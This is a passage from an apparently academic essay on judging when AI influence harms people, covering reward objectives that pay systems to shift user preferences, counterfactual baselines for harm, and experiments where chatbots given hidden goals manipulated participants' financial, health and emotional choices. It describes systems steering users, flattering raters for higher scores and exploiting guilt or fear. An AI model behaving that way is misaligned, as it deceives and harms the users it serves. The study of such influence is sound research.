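Carroll and colleagues put the problem in a form that applies to training. The usual model of a system's decisions, a Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores every step. Their version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, written θ. This covers anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's action at each step can change θ as well as the world:

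T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that taking action a in world state s and cognitive state θ leads to s′ and θ′. If one policy is best under every reachable reward function, there is no conflict. Otherwise the model is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to choose which θ's reward function to use to score each step.

To see how much the choice matters, let Nora's scores be points per year. If the app draws her in, her old preferences score the first year and her new ones apply after that. The third column below applies the paper's eight training objectives to a system that plans ten years ahead for Nora:

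| Objective | Each step scored by | What it favours for Nora | Trouble elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Preferences at that step | The feed | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | Preferences at the end | The feed | Rewards influence even more freely |
| Initial reward | Preferences at the start | The quiet life | Can lock people into the preferences they start with |
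| Natural shifts | Preferences she would have had without the system | The quiet life | Can still reward unwelcome influence |
| Constrained real-time | Current preferences, which must develop as they would have without the system | The quiet life | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Current preferences, looking one step ahead | The quiet life | Ignores later costs |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Can still move people away from that set |
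| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | The quiet life | Often allows only inaction |

Under real-time reward, the feed earns 30 points in the first year and 80 in each later year, compared with 70 a year for the quiet life. Both total 350 points after five years, so a system that plans further ahead will draw her in. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple models with two sets of preferences and no way back from the second. A system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the long-run average reward after it is higher than any the system could achieve without it.

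Final reward removes even the initial loss. It scores the first year by Nora's new preferences too, so the feed earns 80 against 70 from the start. Initial reward protects her only if training begins before her preferences change. If training begins afterwards, the system will try to keep her on the feed and will pull her back if she starts to lose interest.

Making a system plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender can show clickbait, which pleases users briefly and then makes them lose faith in its recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead keeps showing clickbait, while one that plans further ahead stops.

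The objectives that reward influence most readily are also close to current practice. According to Carroll and colleagues, training recommenders to maximise engagement over time resembles using the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles using the final one, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. Flattery that wins over the rater therefore earns a higher score. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions. The paper's examples are tiny and invented, so they prove that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it does with real users.

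Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows a person's preferences and exactly how they would change. This makes their conclusion stronger, since the disagreement remains even when nobody is uncertain about the facts. They also show that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems sinister and one in which it seems welcome. Nora's four scores, for example, could also fit a story in which a music app, not a video feed, influenced her and drew her into a choir. Many people who thought the feed had harmed her would say the choir had done her good, and nothing in the scores could explain the difference.

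## How does the same influence change from benefit to harm?

Nora's feed changed the preferences we would use to judge it. The bank's customer is a simpler case because her preference to be financially better off stays the same, so we can change only the baseline.

Suppose we score her finances, including debts, from 0 to 100 five years later. The scores are invented. The assistant steers her into the favoured fund, and she ends at 50. With no assistant, she would have left her money in the ordinary account and reached 40. A neutral assistant would have listed every fund with its charges, and she would have reached 60. An ideal adviser would have told her to clear her credit card first, and she would have reached 80.

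Two variants use the same conversation. In one, the baseline is the assistant's usual behaviour, which is to steer everyone the same way. In the other, a rival bank would have sold her the same fund if the assistant had said nothing.

| Compared with | She would have reached | Verdict on the influence |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | Benefit of 10 |
| Neutral assistant | 60 | Harm of 10 |
| Ideal advice | 80 | Harm of 30 |
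| The assistant's usual steering | 50 | No harm |
| No assistant, but a rival sells her the same fund | 50 | No harm |

The customer, the fund and the assistant's replies are the same in every row. The influence is a benefit compared with any alternative that would have left her below 50, and a harm compared with any that would have left her above 50. The bank could truthfully advertise that customers do better with the assistant than without it, even while a consumer group truthfully complains that the assistant leaves them 10 points worse off. In the last row, the remedies for preemption would not change the verdict to harm. If we hold the rival's silence fixed, she would have reached 40, so the influence is again a benefit of 10.

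The definition from Beckers and colleagues doesn't require choosing a single alternative, but its result still depends on the default utility, which caps the harm. If silence, the neutral list and the ideal advice were all available, the harm would be 0 with a default utility of 50 or less, 10 with 60, 20 with 70, and 30 with 80. The bank and the customer would then argue about the default utility instead of the baseline. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain are similarly disagreeing about the right default.

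### When the baseline changes the decision

So far, the baseline has affected only how we describe the influence. It can also affect what a system does if the system gives harm extra weight, as the harm-penalised objective does.

Suppose half of the bank's users have card debts and half have none, and the bank can't tell which are which. The assistant can send a hard sell for the favoured fund or a gentle suggestion to save a little each month. Without either message, users might get no advice, or they might get the bank's standard leaflet about investing. These scores are also invented:

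| | Users with debts | Users without debts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard sell | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Gentle suggestion | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| No advice | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Standard leaflet | 20 | 60 | 40 |

To calculate expected harm, we compare outcomes for each type of user separately and then average the harm. Users who have debts end up 10 points worse off with the hard sell than with no advice, and nobody else ends up worse off, so the hard sell's expected harm is 5. The gentle suggestion makes everyone 8 points better off than no advice, so it does no harm.

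Using the leaflet as the baseline gives the opposite result. The hard sell is 10 points better than the leaflet for both types of user, so it does no harm. The gentle suggestion is 28 points better than the leaflet for users with debts but 12 points worse for the others, so its expected harm is 6 points.

| Message and default | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net effect | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
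| Hard sell, against no advice | 15 | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| Gentle suggestion, against no advice | 8 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
| Hard sell, against the leaflet | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Gentle suggestion, against the leaflet | 14 | 6 | 8 | 42 |

With λ = 1, a system whose default is no advice sends the gentle suggestion, which scores 48 to the hard sell's 45. If the default is the leaflet, the same system sends the hard sell, which scores 50 to the gentle suggestion's 42. The choice changes even though both defaults average 40 and the hard sell's net effect is 2 points higher in each case. The gentle suggestion scores higher under the no-advice default whenever λ is above 0.4, while the hard sell scores higher under the leaflet default at any positive λ.

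The choice reverses because the leaflet and the hard sell both work badly for users with debts. These users have little to lose when the hard sell replaces the leaflet, while users without debts lose 12 points when the gentle suggestion replaces it. If the leaflet instead left users with debts at 60 and the others at 20, its average would still be 40, and half of all users would still end at each score. But the expected harm of the hard sell would then be 15, and the system would send the gentle suggestion, which would score 42 to the hard sell's 35.

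A bank that wanted to use the hard sell could start posting the leaflet to all its customers, and then argue that they would get the leaflet if it didn't use the hard sell. Anyone who checked only the average score would see no change, because customers average 40 with or without the leaflet.

### Is a harm-averse system inconsistent?

A choice that depends on the default in this way may seem irrational. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, discuss a rule that counts a loss twice as much as a gain, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. They apply it to a choice between two games, the first killing one player in six and the second one in seven. Suppose the riskier game is the default, and a player's fate in one game is independent of what his fate would be in the other. Out of every 42 players, switching to the safer game would save six and kill five who would have survived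 the riskier one. Since the five deaths count as ten, the rule recommends staying with the riskier game.

This absurd result depends on which game is the default. If the safer game is the default, switching would save five players and kill six, so under the rule the player should stay there too. With λ at 1, the rule favours whichever game the player starts with.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) shows that the same numbers can look more reasonable in another setting. In its example, a judge can release someone before trial or impose cash bail, which may lead to detention. Five in six people would avoid rearrest if released, and six in seven would with bail. Bail would prevent rearrest for about 14% of people but cause it for about 12%. A judge might give more weight to the second group because the state's coercion caused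 the harm. There is a reason to treat release as the default, since we normally expect the state to justify detaining people, but there is no similar reason to treat either game of Russian roulette as the default.

Koch and colleagues also prove that rules of this kind can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. The proof requires preferences to cover both what did happen and what would have happened under each option. If preferences cover only what did happen, the rankings can be circular when the comparison depends on which options are available, as in Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example. The rankings are not circular when the context is the same for every option.

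By this standard, the system that sends the gentle suggestion and the one that sends the hard sell are both consistent. They behave differently because their designers built different defaults into their objectives. The proof is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't help us choose between the two defaults.

Gelman and Mikhaeil instead propose averaging the results of each option before comparing the options. For the bank's users as a group, both defaults then count as 40 and neither message does harm, so the system sends the hard sell with either default. Koch and colleagues object that, under mild conditions, this procedure makes the same recommendations as a rule that gives harm no extra weight. In the bank's case, it removes the dependence on the default only by ignoring the 10 points that users with debts lose compared with no advice.

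### What stays the same

The ranking of messages by their average net effect does not depend on the baseline. By the benefit-minus-harm theorem, the net effect of a message is its expected utility minus that of the default. If we compare messages a and a′ against the same default, the default cancels out:

(E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x]) − (E[U | a′, x] − E[U | ā, x]) = E[U | a, x] − E[U | a′, x]

The bank's customer is therefore 10 points better off with the neutral list than with steering, whichever baseline is used. Compared with no assistant, the list benefits her by 20 points and steering benefits her by 10. Compared with ideal advice, the list harms her by 20 points and steering harms her by 30. People who disagree about whether the assistant harmed her can still agree that it should have listed every fund.

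But a message can rank first and still leave many people worse off, as the hard sell does. The ranking also depends on how we score the outcomes, as in the tuberculosis example.

We can also conclude that an influence was harmful without choosing a baseline if the person ends up worse off than under every candidate. If the customer had finished at 35, she would have been worse off than under any of the alternatives in the first table, and the harm would be between 5 and 45 points, depending on the baseline. If the assistant had also changed her preferences, we would need the same result by both the old and the new ones. We can't show in the same way that an influence was beneficial if ideal advice is one of the candidates, because no influence can leave a person better off than ideal advice would.

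This test depends on which candidates we include. After the hard sell, users with debts finish at 30, which is lower than with no advice but higher than with the leaflet, so adding the leaflet to the list removes the verdict of harm. If we also included a fraudster who would have taken everything, almost nobody would fall below every candidate. It seems reasonable to exclude alternatives that would themselves wrong the user, such as fraud or the assistant's own habit of steering, but this means deciding in advance that some kinds of influence are unacceptable, which is the difficulty we met when setting the default to a norm.

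### Reporting harm against several baselines

One proposal is to report results against several baselines instead of choosing one. The bank would report that its assistant is a benefit of 10 compared with no assistant, a harm of 10 compared with a neutral assistant, and a harm of 30 compared with ideal advice.

Some philosophers think claims about harm already involve a comparison with an alternative. Norcross imagines someone who could rescue ten people from a burning building but stops, exhausted, after nine. Rescuing nine is good compared with rescuing eight and bad compared with rescuing all ten. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, argues that when nobody states an alternative, it is hard to specify which one the context supplies, and that we can avoid this problem by always stating the contrast. Norcross, in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*,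 replies that their positions are quite close. Northcott, in *Harm and Causation*, also builds a contrast into the definition of harm and uses it to bring the word's several senses into one scheme.

On this approach, the assistant harmed the customer compared with a neutral list and benefited her compared with silence. Eggleston would object to the qualification, and Carlson raises a different problem. He argues that the counterfactual account, even with contrasts added, cannot explain why harm and benefit matter to what we have reason to do, as they are supposed to. A designer who learns that a message is a benefit of 10 on one baseline and a harm of 30 on another may not know whether to send it, but she can still rank it against the other messages she could send, and that ranking is the same on every baseline. Listing the harm or benefit on each baseline is more useful for describing what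 the assistant did than for deciding what it should do.

Readers of such a report will probably want a single number. If that number is the largest harm and ideal advice is one of the baselines, the other baselines never affect it, because the harm measured against ideal advice is always the largest. Richens and colleagues reject taking the largest harm over all possible defaults because they found the results undesirable in every example they explored.

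Another option is to average over the baselines. For the customer, equal weights on the three main baselines give an expected harm of about 13 points and an expected benefit of about 3. Averaging makes sense when we don't know what would have happened, such as whether she would have found a neutral assistant elsewhere. It makes less sense when people know what would have happened in each case but disagree about which comparison matters, because the weights would hide their disagreement.

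A cautious designer could instead score each message against every baseline and choose the one whose lowest score is highest. With λ = 1, the lowest scores are 45 for the hard sell and 42 for the gentle suggestion, so she would choose the hard sell. If she added as a baseline the leaflet that helps users with debts and fails the others, the hard sell's lowest score would drop to 35, and she would choose the gentle suggestion. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) develops a related method for cases where the data do not show how each person would have responded to the other option. Its rules minimise the largest possible loss compared with an alternative policy, so someone must also choose the alternatives.

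A report also needs to show who bears the harm. Compared with no advice, the hard sell has an expected harm of 5, all of which falls on users with debts, who are each harmed by 10 points. Beckers and colleagues note that we would feel quite differently about a policy that harmed 1,000 people from one poor minority than about one that harmed 1,000 people chosen at random, even if the total harm was the same.

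With these additions, reporting several baselines seems worthwhile. It would at least prevent the bank from publishing the first row of the table without the next two. But the bank should have to name its baselines before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could look for baselines that make its assistant look good.

### Choosing the baseline by purpose

The other proposal is to choose the baseline to suit the purpose of the judgement, as Richens and colleagues do for drugs and negligence. They also describe a trial in which untreated patients receive extra care, and they think the most natural reading of "how beneficial is the treatment?" leaves out the effect of that care. Similarly, suppose customers who don't use the savings assistant can telephone a human adviser. A designer studying the effect of the assistant's replies should leave the adviser out of the comparison, but a manager thinking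 of replacing the telephone line with the assistant should include the adviser.

If the purpose is compensation, we usually try to put someone where she would have been if nobody had wronged her. So the baseline depends on the bank's duties to the customer, which a court would have to settle before it could calculate the harm. If the bank had a duty to list every fund, it owes her the equivalent of 10 points. If its only duty was not to lie, it owes her nothing, because everything the assistant said was true. If it had promised not to contact her at all, it broke that promise, but she is 10 points better off than she would have been if it had stayed silent.

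A designer choosing among messages starts by comparing their average results, which requires no baseline. She needs a baseline only if she gives harm extra weight, usually because causing a loss seems worse than failing to provide a gain. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' account of "do no harm", for example, killing a patient who would have survived untreated counts for more than withholding treatment from one it would have saved.

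This reason favours comparing users with how they would have fared if the company had left them alone. The bank is also responsible for the losses that the leaflet causes to users with debts, so it should not be able to use those losses to make the hard sell look harmless. The default should therefore be no advice, and a system with λ at 1 should send the gentle suggestion. The argument is weaker if the leaflet comes from an independent charity, because the bank's message would then replace something users would have had anyway.

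A regulator considering a ban should compare what would happen with and without it, and the result depends on what it bans. Banning savings assistants would take the customer from 50 to 40, while banning steering would take her to 60 if the bank responded by listing every fund. Banning only this bank's assistant would leave her at 50, because she would buy the same fund from the waiting rival, but banning steering by every bank could still take her to 60. If banks withdrew their assistants instead of making them neutral, she would fall to 40. A regulator would therefore need evidence about how banks are likely to respond, as well as about how customers are doing now.

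## What can experiments show about who was made worse off?

Suppose the bank runs a trial in which it gives the savings assistant to a random half of its new customers and leaves the other half to decide alone. An independent expert then checks each customer's decision and finds that 60% of those with the assistant made a good one, compared with 70% of those without it. If the trial is large, this is good evidence that the assistant lowered the share of good decisions by 10 percentage points.

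But the trial doesn't show which customers the assistant harmed, or even how many. Each customer decided either with the assistant or without it, and nobody can observe what the same person would have done in the other group. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In the sleep-aid example, we could calculate the harm to one user only because we had stipulated how many users were of each type.

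### How many people could the assistant have harmed?

There are four types of customer. Some decide well with or without the assistant, some decide badly either way, some decide well only with it, and the assistant harms the rest, who decide well only without it.

The trial puts limits on the size of this type. Since 70% of customers decide well without the assistant and only 60% decide well with it, at least 10% must switch from a good decision to a bad one. And since everyone it harms decides badly with it, and only 40% of customers do that, it can't harm more than 40%. Both extremes fit the results, as these percentages show:

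| Type of customer | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Decides well either way | 60 | 30 |
| Decides well only without the assistant | 10 | 40 |
| Decides well only with the assistant | 0 | 30 |
| Decides badly either way | 30 | 0 |

In general, if a share p₀ of people decide well without the influence and a share p₁ decide well with it, the share H whom it harms must satisfy

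max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ H ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that these two percentages alone cannot give a narrower range. A bigger trial would measure the 70% and the 60% more precisely, but the range would still run from 10% to 40%.

The range can be wide even when the average effect is zero. In Kallus's example, half of the users shown the old version of a website click, and so do half of those shown the new version. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped half of all users from clicking and made the other half start. So a company that finds no average difference hasn't shown that its change was harmless.

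### What narrows the range?

We could get an exact figure by assuming more. If the assistant helps no one, it harms exactly 10% of customers. If how a customer would decide with the assistant is independent of how she would decide without it, the figure is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. As with the allergy in the medical example, the trial can't show which assumption is right.

A safer method is to divide people into groups using facts recorded before the trial. Suppose a quarter of the customers are beginners and the rest are experienced investors. Among beginners, 10% decide well without the assistant and 30% with it. Among experienced investors, 90% decide well without it and 70% with it. The overall figures are still 70% and 60%, but we can now work out that the assistant harms between 0% and 10% of beginners and between 20% and 30% of experienced investors, or between 15% and 25% of all customers.

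Kallus applied this method to a French trial of support for unemployed people. Moving people from privately run to publicly run counselling slightly raised the share who found work within six months, so the overall figures were consistent with nobody being harmed. Once Kallus took account of the participants' characteristics, the lower limit on the share harmed rose above zero, which means the change must have kept some people from finding a job they would otherwise have found. Kallus couldn't identify those people, and an analyst can only look for groups that do worse on average.

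Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, narrow the range with an assumption about how people respond. They study systems that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers, called a prediction set, and require her to choose from it. A shortlist can help by removing tempting wrong answers, but sometimes it removes the right one. Their no-action baseline is the expert deciding alone. The system harms someone when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the shortlist.

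Their main assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, is that shortening a list never turns an expert's right answer into a wrong one as long as the right answer stays on the list. Under this assumption, the system harms an expert only when she would have been right alone and the list omits the right answer, which forces her to pick a wrong one. Researchers can count such cases from records of experts working alone, before anyone uses the system. But no experiment can confirm the assumption, because it compares two decisions by the same person about the same case.

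A weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, is that shortening the list in this way never lowers the average success rate. Experiments can test this assumption, but it gives only a range for how often the system does harm. Suppose an expert working alone gets 77 out of 100 pictures right. The shortlist leaves out the right answer for 3 of those 77 and includes it for 20 of the 23 she gets wrong. The system then does harm in 3% of cases under the stronger assumption, and in anywhere from 3% to 23% under the weaker one. The figure could reach 23% because, on the pictures where the list includes the right answer, she could make up to 20 errors with the list, as many as she makes alone, and all of them could be on pictures she would otherwise have got right. Straitouri and colleagues report that the gap between the two limits is often large.

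They tested the method on people's attempts to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. Under the stronger assumption, every system that shortened the list of categories caused some harm, and the most accurate systems caused harm in more than 1% of cases. They also give a procedure for keeping the expected harm below a chosen limit. With 99 test cases and a limit of 5%, a rule for shortening the list passes only if at most four cases show harm.

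The stronger assumption would be a poor one for most chatbots. The savings assistant leads customers to a worse fund while the better, cheaper one is still available on the platform, which the assumption rules out. A more suitable assumption might be that a chatbot pushing a bad option never causes anyone to choose a good one. The share of people harmed would then equal the average effect. But this assumption fails if some users notice the pressure and do the opposite.

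### What if chance decides?

These calculations assume there is a fact about what each customer would have done in the other group. In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Pitcovski and Peet (2022) argue that if the laws of physics involve chance, the usual account of such facts makes nearly every claim about harm indeterminate.

On that account, "if I had let go of the ball, it would have fallen" is true only if the ball falls in all the nearest possible worlds where I let go. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics imply a tiny chance that it would hang in the air, so the claim isn't true. Similarly, when someone dies at 20, there is nearly always an equally near world in which she survives but a freak event in her brain leaves her in agony for life, so her death isn't definitely bad for her. By the same reasoning, almost any event could count as anything from terribly harmful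 to highly beneficial.

Pitcovski and Peet consider several repairs. We could say that one world just is the nearest, count what happens in most nearby worlds, or treat worlds with freak events as further away. All of these make ordinary claims about harm true, or very probably true, but they have an odd consequence.

We can adapt one of the paper's examples to an AI message. A woman's life is on course to have a value of −100, when a process begins that would raise it to 150. The message stops that process but also makes possible some extraordinary luck, and she ends up at 200. The message benefited her by 50. Suppose instead that the assistant had stayed silent and she had reached 150. On the repaired accounts, we would compare this with the −100 that the message would normally have led to. Silence would then have benefited her by 250, five times as much as the message did, even though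 it would have left her worse off than the message did. Pitcovski and Peet think the best option may be to reject the counterfactual account, but they know of no other account that explains why death is bad for the person who dies.

The problem is less serious for trials than for judgments about individuals. Even if no fact determines what each customer would have done, we can conclude from a trial that the assistant lowered the average chance of a good decision by 10 percentage points.

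### Nine experiments with one-sided cards

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues consisted of nine experiments, one for each of three subjects in each of three countries. The participants were 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. They first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then turned over the one-sided cards, and the rest chatted for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had one of the two sets of instructions. The researchers call the instructions to use manipulative tactics "explicit steering" and the other set "non-explicit steering".

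After giving their view again, participants chose whether to act on it:

- In public policy, they judged a national policy. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
- In finance, they divided money between the two funds. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra bonus on their strategy.
- In health, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

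Like the funds, the campaign groups and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained to participants afterwards.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. In finance, for example, 65% of those who began on the opposite side to the model switched under explicit steering, compared with 35% of those who began on the opposite side to their cards. The odds of switching were therefore about 1.87 to 1 with the model and 0.54 to 1 with the cards, which gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the table, the figure for explicit steering comes first:

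| Outcome, compared with cards | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Became much surer of their side | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model had the clearest effects on beliefs about finance. Its effects on behaviour were smaller, and they were not statistically significant for donations, requests for a financial adviser or either health behaviour. In health, people who talked to the model under non-explicit steering were less likely than people who read the cards to become surer of their side.

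The study also found that participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these comparisons pooled the people who chatted with the model and those who read the cards, so they show that responses differed between countries, but not whether the model's advantage over the cards did.

### Did more manipulation mean more success?

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, in the public policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the rates at which people changed their beliefs or signed the petition did not differ significantly between the two kinds of steering.

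The type of cue may matter more than the number of cues. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. The cues were also labelled by a model that was about 95% accurate on clear examples but matched people's judgements on only 57% of a harder set.

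Explicit steering did work better on two of the measures outside public policy, making more people surer of their choice of fund and leading more people to switch supplements. The frequency of manipulative cues therefore did not consistently predict success, so counting cues cannot replace measuring what happens to people.

### What do the cards and the changed beliefs show?

The cards are a form of influence, not neutral advice. In finance, each person saw three arguments for one fund and three against the other. This is a default-policy baseline where the default is one-sided marketing, much like the bank's leaflet. It is the right comparison for a company thinking of replacing such marketing with a chatbot, but it doesn't show how people would have decided if nobody had tried to persuade them.

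The choice of baseline also affects which subject looks most dangerous. Under explicit steering, about 55% of people switched sides in health, compared with about 49% in public policy, yet Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was least effective in health. Health looks safer because more people also switched with the cards there, 46% compared with 31% in public policy. The health cards presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group, which Akbulut and colleagues accept may have made them more persuasive.

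The earlier bounds imply that, in finance, between 30% and 65% of the people who started on the other side would have switched after a chat under explicit steering but not after reading the cards. Even the lower limit is a lot of influence. But these figures don't measure harm, because the study used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for bad outcomes, and neither fund was the wrong choice. People switched in both directions between the risky fund and the stable one.

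The behaviours are just as hard to classify. British and American participants who staked their extra $1 or £1 were told they could end up with double, the same or half. If those results were equally likely, staking a dollar would return about $1.17 on average, so a model that persuaded someone to do it may have left that person better off. Akbulut and colleagues used a proxy partly because they couldn't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment. Their results support the claim that a model with a hidden goal can change beliefs about finance and public policy more than one-sided cards do.

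### A neutral assistant and options marked in advance

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to measuring harm because they decided in advance which choices were bad. Their 233 participants each considered three hypothetical situations, either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

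In every situation, the researchers marked one option as optimal and three as harmful. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost too much and did more than the buyer needed, and one with a low price but expensive subscription fees. For emotional problems, the optimal option was to deal with the problem actively. The harmful ones were avoiding it, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself.

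Participants rated the options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The neutral version had instructions to give unbiased help and serve the user's interests. A manipulative version had a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option, and another had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. These were the changes, as percentages of all decisions:

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
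|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: harmful shift | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Purchases: shift towards the best option | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Emotional problems: harmful shift | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Emotional problems: shift towards the best option | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |

(For purchases, the paper's abstract instead gives harmful shifts of 35.8% with the neutral version and 62.3% with the hidden goal, but the gap is large in both sets of figures.) As in the DeepMind study, adding manipulative tactics made little difference to these decisions.

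The baseline is a default policy in the sense that it is how an assistant ought to behave. Compared with it, the hidden goal led to many more choices that the researchers had judged bad. By the earlier bounds, between about 30% and 42% of the decisions about emotional problems would have shifted harmfully with the hidden goal but not with the neutral version. This is much better evidence of harm than a change of belief alone.

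However, a "harmful shift" could be a move from one harmful option to another, which might leave a person no worse off than before. The labels also depend on the researchers' view of what is good for people, but someone might reasonably pay extra for a tracker with more features, or just want to vent to a friend. Participants were judging a fictional user's situation, so nobody bought a bad product or damaged a friendship.

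Another limitation is that nobody made the decisions without AI, which was also true of the sycophancy experiment on real conflicts. Some of the gap may therefore come from the neutral version helping people find the best option. Sabour and colleagues suspect that hidden biases in the neutral version caused some of its harmful shifts. Some people might have changed their minds in the same way after thinking for longer on their own.

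Asking users would not have settled who was worse off. In the purchase scenarios, 87% of people who talked to the version with only a hidden goal found it helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral version. Only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Personal characteristics help a little more, since lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful shifts in purchases. Dividing participants by self-esteem might therefore narrow the bounds, but most of the other associations the study reports for purchases were not statistically significant.

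### Using a manipulative chatbot as the baseline

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment in which 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some of them saw warnings during the conversation that named the chatbot's tactics and explained its incentives. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of participants who saw no warnings.

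The baseline here is the same manipulative chatbot without warnings. The result is good evidence that the warnings reduced its influence, but it doesn't show that people who saw them did as well as they would have with an honest chatbot or no chatbot. It also doesn't show how many people the warnings protected. If the average shift fell from 9 points to 2, for example, everyone might have moved by 2 points, or two people in nine might have moved by 9 points while the rest didn't move.

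## Can someone be manipulated without being made worse off?

A stubborn patient won't take his heart medicine, though it would greatly reduce his chances of another heart attack. A nurse asks him flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg, and he smiles and takes it. Barnhill, in *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, counts this as manipulation even though it is good for the patient. He is better off than if the nurse had said nothing. He is also at least as well off as if she had explained the risks, because an explanation could at best have led him to take the same medicine.

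Honest persuasion can also leave someone worse off. Suppose the savings assistant lists every fund with its charges and explains the risks. The bank's customer buys the cheaper fund, and the market then falls by a third. She would have been better off if the assistant had said nothing, but it did not manipulate her.

On the comparative account, the nurse benefited her patient and the honest assistant harmed its customer. If we instead judged advisers by what they could have foreseen, we would probably excuse the assistant, but we would still find nothing wrong with what the nurse did.

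### Definitions that leave out harm

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most philosophical definitions treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. None of these definitions requires the person to end up worse off.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. An app that flashed images too briefly for its users to notice would fit this definition whether it made them buy a bad product or give up smoking. The definition fits nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips less well, because people usually notice them. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator hides his intention, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone isn't hiding anything. The user can probably also tell that the companion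 chatbot's guilt trip is meant to stop her cancelling.

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle treats manipulation as closer to trickery. He defines it as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. For example, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. A guilt trip is manipulative because it produces more guilt than the situation warrants. But someone who describes starving children vividly to make you as sad as he thinks their suffering deserves is not manipulating you, even though he isn't giving you an argument.

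On Noggle's account, the ideals are those the influencer accepts, so Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the account influencer-centered. It is hard to apply to software, which may have no view about how guilty a user ought to feel. Other philosophers require the resulting mental state to be objectively faulty. That version is easier to apply to a chatbot, but we then have to decide how much guilt is appropriate.

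A persuader may even interfere with someone's reasoning to give her a true belief. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, discusses people who argue for something they consider true and justified, but deliberately leave out accurate information because it might mislead the listener. A health chatbot could do this by omitting an accurate but easily misunderstood statistic about a vaccine. The user would end up with a true belief and probably better health.

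Massimo Renzo's definition helps explain why cases like this still seem manipulative. On his view, a manipulator interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The heart patient has an excellent reason to take his medicine, but he takes it because of the flirting.

In an account based on pressure, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a similar patient. He takes a drug he needs because his doctor has made it clear that she will be upset if he doesn't. Here too, the influence is probably good for him.

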